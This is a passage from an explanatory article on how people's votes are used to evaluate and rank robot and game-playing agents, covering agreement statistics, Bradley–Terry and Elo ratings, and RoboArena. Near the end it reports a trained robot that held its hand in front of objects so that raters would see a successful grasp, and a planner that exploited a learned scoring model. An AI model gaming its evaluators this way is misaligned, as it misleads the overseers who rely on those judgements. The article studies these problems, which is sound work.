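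The gaps between the agents were unusually large. On the first question, the best agent won 93% of its votes, excluding ties, and the worst won 5%. Votes this noisy might not have separated six agents of similar quality.

The same thing can happen with scores. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (2024), people used a five-point scale to rate seven qualities of games, some invented by human participants and others generated by a computer model. Alpha for how human-like a game seemed was only 0.15, but the average rating was 2.81 for games invented by people and 2.12 for one group of generated games, a difference that would almost never arise by chance (*P* ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹³). Because alpha was low for all seven qualities, the researchers relied mainly on mixed models, a type of analysis that can allow for some raters giving higher scores than others.

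### When nearly all the answers are the same

Alpha can be low even if raters agree almost all the time. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) had three raters check each chatbot message for human-like behaviours. Raters agreed 95.57% of the time on whether a message explicitly referred to a friendship or romance with the user, but alpha for that behaviour was 0.101.

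Raters disagreed 4.43% of the time, so an alpha of 0.101 implies that they would have disagreed about 4.9% of the time by chance. That is the rate we would get if raters marked about 2.5% of messages "present" at random. Such raters would agree about 95.1% of the time, and the real raters agreed only slightly more often. The figures also imply that when one rater marked a message as containing such a reference, a second rater agreed only about 12% of the time.

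The last column of this table comes from the same calculation.

| Behaviour | Raw agreement | Alpha | Implied share of "present" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reference to a relationship | 96% | 0.10 | 2.5% |
| Empathy | 56% | 0.11 | About 50% |
| Personal history | 87% | 0.62 | About 21% |

Alpha was almost the same for relationships and empathy, although raw agreement differed by 40 percentage points. Alpha for personal history was six times as high as for relationships, despite lower raw agreement, because raters largely agreed on which messages contained personal history.

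Ibrahim and colleagues partly attribute the low values to the imbalance between "present" and "absent". *ChemExplain* (2026), a test of chemical reasoning, had a similar problem because its quality scores clustered near the top of a five-point scale. It calls this the prevalence paradox and replaces alpha with Gwet's AC2, a version of AC1 for ordered scales. This makes sense if the aim is to show that raters give similar scores. But if they give nearly everything a high score, neither alpha nor AC2 can show that they would recognise a bad item. A low alpha here often means that the sample had too few bad items to test this.

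The judgements that Perrault and colleagues collected on images of repair and installation work are another example. Raw agreement was 90% for equipment labels and 78% for wiring, but alpha was nearly the same, at 0.58 and 0.56. Raw agreement was higher for labels because the answers were more one-sided, with about 14% in the minority, while the answers about wiring were split almost evenly.

This problem hardly arises with paired votes and side coding, because random placement keeps left and right roughly balanced. It can affect success marks, "both failed" votes and agent coding. In *CodingVBench* (2026), three people judged whether videos made by running code matched the request, and they agreed with one another 92% to 96% of the time. But 230 of the 239 videos were successes, so someone who passed every video without watching would match the final labels 96% of the time.

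The same would be true of a robot policy that almost always succeeds. To find out whether raters can recognise its failures, researchers need to include more failures in the sample they use to measure agreement. Ibrahim and colleagues deliberately included extra messages with rare behaviours, but some of those behaviours remained too rare.

### Why raters disagree, and how to find out

Alpha doesn't show why raters disagree. The two attempts may be nearly equal, the instruction may be ambiguous, or the raters may have different priorities or be careless. Each cause calls for a different response, so it's worth checking for them separately.

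If two attempts are nearly equal, careful raters will split, and training won't prevent it. Researchers can check for this by letting raters call ties on a sample of pairs. If the pairs that split raters also get the most ties, the attempts are probably close. The votes on AI-generated interactive worlds in *WorldMark* fit this pattern. Across ten aspects of quality, people's preferences matched an automatic score less often on the aspects where they called more ties (a correlation of −0.76). Ten aspects are few, and the correlation concerns agreement with a score rather than between raters, but near-equal videos should reduce both kinds of agreement.

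Attempts can also look equal because the video hides the difference. Wu and colleagues think their raters struggled with the question about robots because a gap of less than a centimetre can decide whether a door jams, and gaps that small are hard to see. The length of the video may matter too. In *RoboGaze* (2026), two people independently marked failures in each of 914 robot clips. Alpha for the severity of the failures fell from 0.61 in clips of up to 15 seconds to 0.46 in those longer than 80 seconds. Failures in long clips may be harder to judge, and people may also miss or forget more. If new raters agree more when they see the same attempts from a closer camera, or in shorter sections, the earlier videos were part of the problem.

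An ambiguous instruction should divide raters whichever agents they are comparing. Researchers can average the disagreement scores for each instruction, rewrite the instructions with the highest averages, and show them to new raters with the same videos. "Put the carrot near the plate" would probably split raters more often than "put the carrot on the plate", and adding a maximum distance should reduce the splits.

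Perrault and colleagues found a problem of this kind in a request to photograph vehicle damage from about arm's length, where alpha was 0.19, the lowest of their eleven tasks. They decided that a camera distance of 1.5 to 3 metres could reasonably count either way, and did not score AI models on images whose verdict depended on whether that distance counted. Across all tasks, they left out 43 images because of such ambiguities. This is sensible when researchers can't settle what the wording means, although it leaves fewer borderline cases in the test.

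Raters with different priorities disagree in ways that are stable over time. Researchers can detect this by showing raters some of the same pairs again without telling them. If all raters had the same chance of choosing each video and differed only by luck, they would agree with their own earlier votes as often as with other people's. A rater who agrees with their own votes much more often than with other people's, like the one who judged every pair twice for Inbasekar and colleagues, probably has different tastes, although raters may also remember their first answers.

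*RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) takes this idea further by treating differences between people as preferences to be learned. It asks people which actions a robot should take in a given situation, and judges the quality of their answers only by whether each person answers consistently. This approach suits a robot that adapts to its owner. A study of instruction following usually needs one standard for everyone, so stable differences between raters are a sign that they need clearer guidance on what matters most.

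Asking raters separate questions can show where their priorities differ. In *RTSGameBench*, alpha was 0.62 for whether a game matched the request and 0.51 for whether it was fun and balanced. It is plausible that raters agree more on the first question, but 20 pairs of games are too few to be sure. With the two robot arms, researchers could ask which result was closer to the instruction and which movement was better. If raters agree on both answers but split on the overall vote, they are weighing the two differently.

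The best evidence of carelessness comes from pairs with an obvious answer. *Event-Driven Video Generation* (2026), which compared ways of generating video, made 10% of its comparisons obvious, for instance by including a video that didn't match the request. It also repeated some comparisons with the sides swapped. Someone who always clicks left will choose a different video the second time, and someone who clicks at random will do so half the time.

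We can estimate how much carelessness lowers alpha. If a share *c* of votes are random clicks, spread evenly across raters, alpha falls to (1 − *c*)² times what it would otherwise have been. Random clickers get half of the obvious pairs wrong, so if raters miss 5% of those pairs, *c* is about 10%. That would reduce an alpha of 1 to 0.81, or one of 0.50 to about 0.41. Half of all votes would have to be random to lower alpha from 1 to 0.25. So if raters do well on the obvious pairs, carelessness is unlikely to be the main cause of a very low alpha.

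### How a high alpha can mislead

For the robot videos in *R2S-Eval*, side-coded alpha is about 0.71 on LIBERO and 0.73 on the reconstructed scenes. These values were calculated from the share of unanimous pairs, assuming the sides were balanced. If every pair were equally hard, they would mean that raters choose the better video about 92% or 93% of the time.

But 67 of the 200 pairs in each set were probably easier, because one robot succeeded and the other failed. If raters were unanimous on all 67, alpha on the remaining 133 pairs would be about 0.57 for LIBERO and 0.60 for the reconstructed scenes. The true values may be higher, because some of the 67 pairs may have divided raters. The instructions listed smoothness, continuity, task completion and control of force without saying which mattered most, so some raters could have preferred a smooth failure to a clumsy success.

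In a more extreme mixture, where raters are right 98% of the time on four-fifths of the pairs and guess at random on the rest, alpha will be 0.74. That is above Krippendorff's lower threshold, even though the votes on a fifth of the pairs provide no information. If the study compares two strong policies, the pairs on which raters are guessing may be the ones that matter.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect in people's ratings of software documents. For ratings of whether code summaries covered the right content, alpha was 0.75 overall. It was 1 by definition where all three raters gave the same score, 0.54 where two did, and 0.01 where all three differed. In a set of notes explaining changes to programs, nearly half fell into the group with the most disagreement, where alpha was only 0.24 to 0.40.

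Sorting items by how much raters disagreed exaggerates the difference in alpha between the groups, as He and colleagues point out. Suppose three raters each have a 75% chance of being right on every pair. By chance alone, about 44% of the pairs would be unanimous, with an alpha of 1, and the other 56% would have an alpha of −0.33. The second group would look highly controversial even though all the pairs were equally hard. For items with six raters, He and colleagues avoided this by using three raters to sort the items and the other three to measure agreement. With robot videos, researchers can also sort pairs by something that doesn't depend on the votes, such as whether one, both or neither of the robots succeeded.

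Shared bias is harder to detect because the formula is symmetrical. Alpha is 0.81 whether raters pick the better video 95% of the time or the worse one 95% of the time, because the formula uses only the votes and not the outcome.

Clearer rules can increase agreement without making the answers more accurate. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested this with five AI models that judged written text. Clarifying the scoring rules without reference to human scores made the models agree more with one another, but not with people. The researchers chose their comparisons in advance and counted a change in alpha only if it was at least 0.05 and its confidence interval excluded zero. People might respond differently, but a new rule can also lead them to a shared mistake. If alpha rises after the guidelines change, researchers should also check the votes on attempts whose outcome they know.

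Finally, alpha can be high because researchers have removed the pairs that raters disagreed on. If they keep only the unanimous pairs in the example with a 75% chance, alpha rises from 0.25 to 1, but on new pairs it would again be about 0.25. About 96% of the remaining verdicts would be correct, so filtering can still be a reasonable way to build a set of reliable examples.

### Published values for embodied agents

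Few studies of embodied agents seem to publish an alpha for paired votes. Some collect only one vote per pair, which makes alpha impossible to calculate. Others report a simpler measure, such as the share of unanimous pairs in *R2S-Eval*. Studies of related material also report simpler measures. In *GAMEGO*, six experts compared computer-generated games and agreed between 81.7% and 84.7% of the time, depending on the experiment, without correction for chance.

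The most comparable alpha values come from studies in which raters judged different material or gave a different type of answer. In one, *RoboFAC* (2025), people rated the quality of recorded robot movements so that the researchers could remove the poor ones.

| Study | What people judged | Type of answer | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| *R2S-Eval* | Pairs of robot videos | Forced choice | About 0.71 and 0.73 (calculated, assuming balanced sides) |
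| *RTSGameBench* | Pairs of generated strategy games | Win, tie or loss | 0.51 to 0.62 |
| *PlaySuite* | Single videos of agents playing games | Five levels of progress | 0.62 |
| *RoboGaze* | Failures in single robot clips | Severity | 0.58 |
| *RoboFAC* | Single recordings of robot movements | Quality rating | 0.86 |

Only the first row concerns paired votes on embodied agents, and its values depend on an assumption about the sides. The other rows can't serve as a benchmark for such votes. For example, squared distances penalize small disagreements lightly, and recordings that range from very good to very bad are easier to rate consistently than two good attempts at the same task. *RoboFAC* used squared distances and removed 3,809 of about 12,400 recordings because of their ratings, so the recordings probably varied widely in quality.

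There is therefore too little evidence to say what alpha is normal for paired votes on robots or game-playing agents. An alpha of 0.3 could come from attentive raters comparing two excellent policies, or from inattentive ones comparing a good policy with a bad one. To tell which case they are looking at, readers need to know how the researchers chose the pairs, how often each agent succeeded and how raters did on the obvious pairs.

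## How do votes become a ranking, and how many are needed?

With two agents, the one that wins more votes ranks higher. With three or more, a simple count can mislead because some agents may have faced weaker opponents. Suppose a third, clumsy arm joins the slow arm and the quick arm. The slow arm beats the quick arm by 30 votes to 20, and the quick arm beats the clumsy arm by 80 to 20. A table of win rates would put the quick arm first, with 67% of its votes (100 of 150) to the slow arm's 60% (30 of 50), although the quick arm lost to the slow arm.

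### The Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model allows for the quality of the opposition by giving each agent a strength. If two agents have strengths *s*₁ and *s*₂, the chance that the first wins a vote is

P(first beats second) = *s*₁ / (*s*₁ + *s*₂).

Software searches for the strengths that make the actual votes most likely. With those strengths, each agent's expected number of wins under the model equals its actual number. In this example, strengths of 6, 4 and 1 fit exactly.

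| Match-up | Votes | Model's win rate for the first arm |
|---|---|---|
| Slow against quick | 30–20 | 6/10 = 60% |
| Quick against clumsy | 80–20 | 4/5 = 80% |
| Slow against clumsy | None | 6/7 = 86% |

The slow arm now ranks first, and the model also predicts the result of a match-up that no rater has seen. Only the ratios between strengths matter, so strengths of 60, 40 and 10 would mean the same thing. An agent that wins every vote would get an infinite strength, so researchers often add a small penalty for extreme values. The match-ups must also connect all the agents, because if two groups never meet, the votes can't show which group is better.

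Researchers treat ties in several ways. Suppose the slow arm wins 30 votes, the quick arm wins 10, and 60 are ties. Jangir and colleagues leave out ties, which here would make the slow arm three times as strong as the quick one. Counting each tie as half a win for both arms gives a 60–40 result and makes the slow arm only 1.5 times as strong. Davidson's extension adds a number for how common ties are, and makes them most likely between agents of equal strength. With only these two arms, it would keep the three-to-one ratio and also predict the 60 ties. With more agents, the same number applies to every match-up, so an unusually high share of ties in one match-up pulls those two agents' strengths together.

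A single strength per agent can't describe a cycle. Suppose the slow arm beats the quick arm 60–40, the quick arm beats the clumsy arm 60–40, and the clumsy arm beats the slow arm 60–40. The model gives all three the same strength and predicts 50% for every match-up. This could happen if raters looked mainly at the result in one match-up and at the movement in another. It could also happen by chance, since majority votes among three equally good agents form a cycle a quarter of the time. Researchers can judge which explanation is more plausible by comparing the model's predictions with the actual win rates. With 100 votes per match-up, chance would produce a mismatch this large less than once in 1,000 times. In that case, they should publish the results of each match-up, because no ranking of the three arms would describe the votes well.

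### Elo and TrueSkill

Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess player, devised his rating system for chess players, whose skill changes over time. It uses the same curve as Bradley–Terry but in different units, and it updates two players' ratings after every game. An agent with a lead of *d* points has an expected win rate of

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

A 100-point lead therefore means winning 64% of the time. In the three-arm example, the slow arm would be 70 points ahead of the quick arm, and the quick arm would be 241 points ahead of the clumsy arm.

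After each vote, an agent's rating changes by *K* × (result − expected result). The result is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 0.5 for a tie, and *K* controls how much each vote can change the rating. Suppose *K* is 20 and the slow arm is 100 points ahead, which makes its expected result 0.64. If it wins, it gains 7.2 points (20 × 0.36). If it loses, it drops 12.8 points. If it ties, it drops 2.8 points, because 0.5 is below its expected result. The quick arm's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

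Elo ratings depend on the order of the votes, because each vote adjusts the ratings left by earlier ones. If two arms start level and the slow arm wins five votes and then loses five, it ends up 23 points behind. In the reverse order, it ends up 23 points ahead. Bradley–Terry would rate the arms as equal in both cases. Giving recent results more weight makes sense for a chess player who is improving, but a robot policy usually stays the same throughout a study, so Bradley–Terry is the better choice once all the votes are in. Many leaderboards calculate strengths with Bradley–Terry and then convert them to Elo points, so "Elo score" often describes only the scale.

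TrueSkill, the Microsoft system that chose match-ups in the 2022 BASALT contest, gives each agent a skill estimate and expresses the uncertainty of that estimate as a standard deviation. With the usual settings, a new agent starts at 25 with an uncertainty of 8.3. If it beats another newcomer, it moves to 29.4 and the loser to 20.6, and the uncertainty of both falls to 7.2. Estimates move further when the result is surprising or the agent has few votes. TrueSkill treats a tie as evidence that the two performances were within a set margin of each other. If the two newcomers tied, both would stay at 25, but their uncertainty would fall to 6.5.

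Neither Elo nor TrueSkill solves the problem of cycles. Elo ratings would stay close together, and their order would depend on the latest votes. TrueSkill would rate the three arms about equal, with shrinking uncertainty, even though every match-up still had a clear favourite.

### How RoboArena ranked seven policies

Atreya and colleagues tested several ranking methods on physical robots in the first RoboArena study, which compared seven policies at seven universities. In each of 612 blinded comparisons, a server picked two policies at random, and an evaluator ran both on a task of their choice and voted for one.

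To check the resulting rankings, the team needed a better estimate of how good each policy was. After each of the 612 comparisons, evaluators ran the other five policies on the same task and gave each a progress score. This made 4,284 rollouts (612 × 7), and the team used the policies' average progress scores to produce a reference ranking.

The team also designed a ranking model that allows for differences between tasks. If a task is so easy that both policies nearly always complete it, or so hard that neither does, a vote on it is weak evidence of which policy is better. The model therefore divides tasks into groups and calculates

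P(A beats B) = sum over groups of *w* × *q*A × (1 − *q*B).

Here *w* is the share of comparisons that belong to a group, and *q*A and *q*B are the chances that policies A and B complete a task in that group. Each chance depends on the policy's overall strength, the difficulty of the group, and an adjustment if the policy is unusually good or bad at that kind of task. The software infers the groups from the votes, without anyone labeling them.

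Suppose the slow arm completes 60% of the tasks in one group and the quick arm 40%. The slow arm will be the only one to succeed 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), and the quick arm 16% of the time. In a group where both complete 95% of tasks, each will be the only one to succeed about 5% of the time, so clear wins should be rare under the model.

Atreya and colleagues compared these rankings with a conventional test of 17 fixed tasks and 44 rollouts per policy. The vote-based rankings matched the reference ranking considerably better than the fixed tasks did, and the task-aware model matched it best, ahead of Elo and ordinary Bradley–Terry. The likely reason is that RoboArena's evaluators gave the policies hundreds of different instructions, and a policy meant for general use may do well on 17 familiar tasks but badly elsewhere.

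The test favoured RoboArena in one respect, because the reference ranking used the same tasks as the votes, and 1,224 of its 4,284 rollouts came from the comparisons. The fixed-task results came from different scenes, so they were less likely to match the reference ranking. A new set of varied tasks would have been a fairer reference for both methods.

The task-aware model also needs testing on new data. By default it has 60 task groups, so it estimates 420 adjustments for seven policies from only 612 votes. A penalty keeps the adjustments small, but a model this flexible can easily fit noise. It also treats a win as meaning that one policy succeeded and the other failed, although evaluators often preferred one of two successful attempts.

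### Were 100 comparisons enough?

Atreya and colleagues drew random subsets of their votes and found that about 100 comparisons gave a good ranking. That is fewer than five votes for each of the 21 match-ups among the seven policies. So few can be enough because the model combines direct and indirect evidence, and because some of the policies were far apart.

But a ranking can match the reference well overall and still have the best policies in the wrong order. In *AnyRank*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2026) reanalysed RoboArena data and listed the seven policies' average progress on a scale from 0 to 1. Five policies scored between 0.40 and 0.46, one scored 0.35, and the worst scored 0.05. Atreya and colleagues used Pearson correlation as one of their two main measures of accuracy. Swapping the top five policies' scores to reverse their order would still give a correlation of 0.97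 with the original scores, because the worst policy is so far behind. A buyer choosing between the top two policies would learn very little from that figure.

Badithela and colleagues therefore used a stricter standard. Their method limits the chance of putting any two policies in the wrong order to 10%, and leaves policies unranked relative to each other when the evidence is too weak. Even with 5,106 rollouts, it couldn't separate the top five policies and could only place them above the sixth, and the sixth above the seventh. Bradley–Terry gave a complete order from the same evaluations, but the second and third policies had swapped places since 2,450 rollouts, as had the fourth and fifth.

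In a smaller analysis of four policies, Bradley–Terry ranked PG-Diff first, while the full data supported π₀-FAST. Bradley–Terry had less data, since each scene provided one vote but progress scores for several policies. Badithela and colleagues call its order incorrect, but they judge correctness by average progress, and evaluators sometimes vote for the policy with less progress. Some of the apparent errors may therefore reflect a difference between what people prefer and what progress scores measure. That difference less easily explains why the order changed as data accumulated.

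Only one evaluator voted on each RoboArena comparison, and that person also chose the task. Researchers therefore can't tell from the votes how well evaluators agree, or whether a policy won because of the task or because of the evaluator's taste. But the system stores videos of the rollouts, so researchers could ask other people to vote on a random sample without running the robots again.

### RoboArena in 2026

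RoboArena has since become a public leaderboard that ranks policies using the Bradley–Terry model with Davidson's extension for ties. It released data in August 2025 and February 2026, and the data vendor Claru lists a July release with 10,783 episodes on its catalogue page *roboarena datadump 07 17 2026*. Other researchers compare their results with RoboArena's ratings. *MESA* (2026), a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, agrees with RoboArena on the strongest methods but ranks two middling ones in the opposite order. A swap like this may not be meaningful if the policies perform similarly, so readers need to know how uncertain both rankings are.

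*China just beat Nvidia on a global robotics ranking* (Feng, 2026) reported in June 2026 that a policy from the Chinese company Spirit AI ranked first with 1,924 points, followed by two Nvidia policies with 1,881 and 1,763. On the usual Elo scale, its 43-point lead over the second-place policy means winning about 56% of the time. Confirming a lead that small takes several hundred votes between the two policies, or equivalent evidence from their other match-ups.

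The same month, Pertsch (2026), one of the leaderboard's maintainers, announced in *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena* that they had found "some evidence of benchmark manipulation" and had taken steps to protect the results. According to *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, some teams volunteered to evaluate policies but often didn't finish their assigned evaluations. The leaderboard now marks policies with few evaluations, and the article describes Spirit's policy as competing for first place "with low confidence".

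Unfinished evaluations do little harm if they are random, but they can distort the ranking if evaluators abandon some results more often than others. Suppose a policy wins half of its comparisons, but evaluators abandon half of those it is losing. Its recorded win rate rises to 67% (50 wins and 25 losses), equivalent to a 120-point Elo lead, which is nearly three times the gap between the top two policies in June. A marker for small samples wouldn't reveal this bias, because collecting more votes doesn't reduce it. Leaderboard operators can guard against it by publishing each team's completion rate and checking whether unfinished comparisons tend to involve particular policies.

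### How many votes separate two agents?

The number of votes needed depends mainly on how much better one agent is than the other. The table shows roughly how many independent votes would give an 80% chance of detecting the better agent's lead with a 5% significance test. The numbers apply when raters must choose one of two agents.

| Better agent's true win rate | Elo lead | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
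| 55% | 35 | 780 |
| 60% | 70 | 190 |
| 64% | 100 | 100 |
| 75% | 191 | 30 |

Halving the win rate's distance from 50% requires about four times as many votes. A study with 100 votes per match-up will therefore detect most 100-point leads but miss most 35-point ones. With a 35-point lead, the better agent would still get more votes more than 80% of the time, but usually by too little to rule out luck.

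These figures are for one planned test. Seven agents form 21 match-ups, and if all seven were equally good, 21 separate tests would probably produce at least one false winner. A simple remedy is to divide the permitted error equally among the match-ups, but this makes each test much stricter. Badithela and colleagues instead settle match-ups one at a time, pass the unused share of the permitted error to the remaining ones, and run more trials of policies that are still in doubt. This cut the number of robot trials by up to half.

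Researchers who keep checking the results and stop as soon as one agent is ahead also increase the risk of a false winner. If they apply a 5% test at ten evenly spaced points, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. They can fix the number of votes in advance or use a method that allows repeated checks, as AnyRank does.

*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ranking on a much larger scale, using 5,699 blinded comparisons of eight AI systems at 124 sites over 41 days. Five of the systems were robot policies, and three were general-purpose AI models controlling robots. Evaluators chose tasks in places such as homes, offices and factories, and rated each task's difficulty from 1 to 10.

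Their main ranking is based on whether each attempt succeeded, not on votes. It gives each system an ability and each task a difficulty, and the chance of success depends on the gap between the two. Success data, unlike a tied vote, distinguish two successes, which suggest an easy task, from two failures, which suggest a hard one. The evaluator's difficulty rating provides a starting estimate, which the results can change.

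This approach is weak here because the systems seldom succeeded. None had a success rate above 13% in any of the six task categories. If one system succeeds 13% of the time and another 8%, and their results are independent, only one of them will succeed in about 19% of comparisons. In the rest, success gives no direct reason to prefer either. Votes and progress scores can still distinguish between two failures, so ranking weak systems with them may take fewer trials.

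Nguyen and colleagues also tested adaptive pairing, which favours match-ups whose results are still uncertain. It reached about 90% agreement with the full ranking after 400 to 500 comparisons, while choosing match-ups evenly took about 1,000. These figures are compatible with RoboArena's 100 because the two studies compared different systems and measured success differently. A ranking can also agree with the full one and still be wrong, since any bias in the full data will affect the smaller samples too.

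More votes make a ranking more precise only for the conditions in which the votes were collected. In a separate test, Nguyen and colleagues trained the five robot policies on the same demonstrations of each task and ranked them on four types of robot. Agreement among the four rankings was only 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, so more votes on one type of robot would not have shown which policy was best on another.

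### More pairs or more raters per pair?

Researchers collecting 600 votes could show 600 video pairs to one rater each or 200 pairs to three raters each. Three votes on the same pair give partly the same information, because all three raters see the same lucky or unlucky rollouts.

The effective number of votes measures this overlap. It is the number of votes on separate pairs that would estimate an agent's win rate equally well. With *k* raters per pair, it is roughly

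total votes / (1 + (*k* − 1)*a*),

where *a* is alpha with each vote recorded by the agent that won it (agent coding). If *a* is 0, every vote counts in full. If *a* is 1, three votes on a pair are worth one. Side-coded alpha would be the wrong choice here, because it also counts the raters' shared preference for the better agent, which is what the study is trying to estimate.

In the ten-pair carrot example, agent-coded alpha was 0.28. The table shows how much information 600 votes would provide at that alpha. The last column is the margin of error for an agent that wins about half of its votes.

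| Raters per pair | Video pairs | Effective votes | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 600 | ±4.0 points |
| 2 | 300 | 469 | ±4.5 points |
| 3 | 200 | 385 | ±5.0 points |
| 5 | 120 | 283 | ±5.8 points |
| 10 | 60 | 170 | ±7.5 points |

Higher agreement makes repeat votes less useful for ranking. However many people vote on the same 200 pairs, the effective number of votes can't exceed 714 (200/0.28), because the ranking still depends on what the agents happened to do in those pairs.

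So if recording a new pair costs next to nothing, as it may in simulation, one rater per pair is best for the ranking, apart from a random subset with several raters to measure agreement. On a physical robot, someone has to reset the scene twice and watch both attempts, and that can cost much more than a vote. If recording a pair costs *c* times as much as collecting one vote, the best number of raters per pair is about

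√(*c* × (1 − *a*) / *a*).

With *a* = 0.28 and *c* = 10, this gives five raters. Suppose the budget would pay for 1,000 votes if the videos already existed. With one rater per pair, it would cover about 91 pairs and 91 votes. With five, it would cover about 67 pairs, but their 333 votes would provide as much information as about 157 independent votes.

Repeat votes are also useful when researchers need the right answer for each pair, such as when testing an automatic judge. If three raters are each right 75% of the time and make mistakes independently, their majority is right 84% of the time (0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25). But a majority vote amplifies errors that most raters share. If each rater is right only 40% of the time, perhaps because the quick arm looks more capable, the majority of three is right only 35% of the time.

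Majority verdicts are less useful for ranking. Suppose two agents are almost equally good overall, three raters judge each of 200 pairs of videos, and each rater picks the better video 75% of the time. The 200 majority verdicts are then worth about 378 single votes on separate pairs. Keeping all 600 individual votes is slightly better, at about 400, because a 3–0 result then counts for more than a 2–1 result. Spreading the 600 votes over 600 separate pairs would make them worth the full 600.

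### Intervals for repeated raters, tasks and rollouts

Votes can also be correlated because the same person cast them. Suppose 20 raters each judge 50 different video pairs, and the slow arm wins 55% of the 1,000 votes. If we treat the votes as independent, the 95% interval is 55% ± 3.1 points, which excludes 50% and suggests the slow arm is better. But if raters' long-run preference for the slow arm varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the correct interval is about 55% ± 5.3 points, which includes 50%.

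Doubling the number of votes from the same 20 people would narrow that interval only to about ±4.9 points. Asking 40 people for 25 votes each would narrow it to ±4.3 points without adding any votes. A few very active raters widen the interval, because the ranking then depends heavily on their tastes.

Tasks and rollouts cause similar problems. If an agent is unusually good at putting carrots on plates, ten votes on carrot tasks are weaker evidence of its general ability than ten votes on different tasks. If researchers compare one lucky rollout with five different opponents, the luck can produce five wins. A correction for repeat votes on the same video pair wouldn't account for the shared rollout, because the five pairs are different.

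Jangir and colleagues calculate robust intervals, also called sandwich intervals, for the strengths of the six policies in RobotArena ∞. An ordinary interval assumes that the votes vary as much as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. A robust interval instead estimates this variation from the actual differences between the votes and the model's predictions. This gives some protection when the model is only approximately right, for example because an agent's win rate varies between tasks in a way that a single strength can't describe.

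But their formula adds up those differences vote by vote, as if every vote were independent, so the intervals don't account for votes that share a rater, task or rollout. The intervals also leave out uncertainty about ties, which the calculation excludes, and any bias that all raters share.

The 8,749 votes average about eight per combination of match-up and scene. If each combination had only one video pair, and *a* was 0.28 as in the carrot example, the votes would be worth about 2,900 independent ones and the intervals should be about 1.75 times as wide. This is only an illustration, since the real value of *a* could be higher or lower. With so many votes, the gap between the best and worst policies could easily still be clear with wider intervals, but neighbouring policies might no longer be distinguishable.

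Researchers commonly fix this either by adapting the robust formula, summing the differences within each group before combining the groups, or by using a bootstrap, drawing whole groups at random and refitting the ranking each time. For RobotArena ∞, they could draw from the 70 scenes and keep all the votes on each scene together. This would account for both repeated tasks and repeated rollouts, because every rollout belongs to a single scene. To account for repeated raters as well, they could draw raters and scenes separately and weight each vote by how often both its rater and its scene came up.

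These methods need a reasonable number of groups. In the first RoboArena study, evaluators at the same university may have shared habits, which is a reason to group votes by university, but seven universities are too few for a dependable bootstrap. A simpler check is to leave out one university at a time and see whether the ranking changes.

If two agents' rating intervals don't overlap, the agents very probably differ, but they may also differ when the intervals overlap. Suppose two independent ratings are 30 points apart and each has a standard error of 10 points. Their 95% intervals overlap, yet the difference has a standard error of only about 14 points, so it is statistically significant. Researchers should therefore publish an interval for the difference between neighbouring agents, or group agents whose ratings can't be distinguished statistically.

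## Do votes track whether the instruction was carried out?

A narrow interval suggests that an agent's lead in the votes is real. It doesn't show that the agent followed instructions better, because all the raters can be wrong about a video for the same reason.

### Attempts that only look right

The best-known case of votes rewarding an agent for only appearing to succeed comes from training rather than evaluation. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes joint work with DeepMind in which a person repeatedly watched two short clips of a simulated agent and picked the one closer to the goal. Software estimated from these choices what the person would approve of, and the agent learned to get more approval. One agent learned a backflip from about 900 choices, which took less than an hour of the person's time. But a robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned to hold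 its hand in front of them, which looked like a successful grasp from the camera's angle.

The researchers addressed this by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge. More raters would not have solved the problem, because they would all have seen the same flat picture of a hand overlapping an object and could have voted for it unanimously.

The robot learned this trick because training rewarded whatever won approval. In an ordinary evaluation the votes don't change the agent, so such illusions should be rarer. They can still happen by accident, for example if a gripper closes just in front of the carrot. And if developers keep whichever version of a policy wins the most votes, they are again rewarding whatever wins approval. Atreya and colleagues acknowledge this risk for RoboArena, but thought in 2025 that robot policies were still too limited for it to be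 likely.

A model trained on accurate votes about recorded attempts can still be unreliable for new movements. In *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), the authors compared clips of simulated robot tasks, and their choices matched the true ranking on 97.6% of the pairs they could decide. They trained a model to score movements the way the labellers would, then had a planner search for movements with high scores. When the model was trained on one author's 300 choices about opening a drawer, a gentle search opened the drawer in all 20 runs. A harder search left it shut in all 20, with the arm pulling about 10 centimetres short of the handle. The problem doesn't arise on every task, since harder search did help with opening a window.

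Raters can also judge a video correctly when the video misrepresents what happened. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) tested AI models that generate videos predicting the result of a robot's movements. Three volunteers watched generated videos of 15 movements that had failed in reality. By majority vote, they judged 8 of the 15 successful, and their individual totals were 8, 7 and 8. None of them chose "unclear". The volunteers had probably described what was on the screen, but the videos showed successes that hadn't happened. When a modified model generated the videos, they judged none of the 15 successful.

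### DeepMind's test of judgement from recordings

*Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022) introduced DeepMind's Standardised Test Suite, the main past test of whether people can judge agents from recordings. People watched videos singly rather than in pairs and marked each one as a success or a failure.

The team chose 160 situations from recordings of two people playing in the Playhouse, the simulated house. In each situation, software first replayed the original player's movements. The agent then took over, for instance just after the other player had said "take the ball from the shelf". Each agent attempted every situation ten times, which produced 1,600 recordings per agent. Annotators marked the first moment when the agent succeeded or failed.

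To measure the annotators' accuracy, the team mixed in reference episodes, recordings whose correct label was already known. Annotators achieved close to 90% balanced accuracy on them, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that annotators recognised.

The team also compared three ways of ranking agents with the judgements of people who had interacted with them live.

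| Basis for ranking agents | Rank correlation with live judgements |
|---|---|
| People's success marks on recordings | 0.81 |
| Scripted tasks with programmed checks | 0.64 |
| How well the agent predicted recorded human actions | 0.46 |

Marking recordings also took less than a sixth of the human time that live evaluation took. The significance levels given for the two automatic measures imply a sample of only about 19 agents. If the 0.81 comes from the same agents, its 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.55 to 0.93, so some of the advantage over scripted tasks could be due to chance. Live judgements are also an imperfect standard, because people tended to give weaker agents easier instructions.

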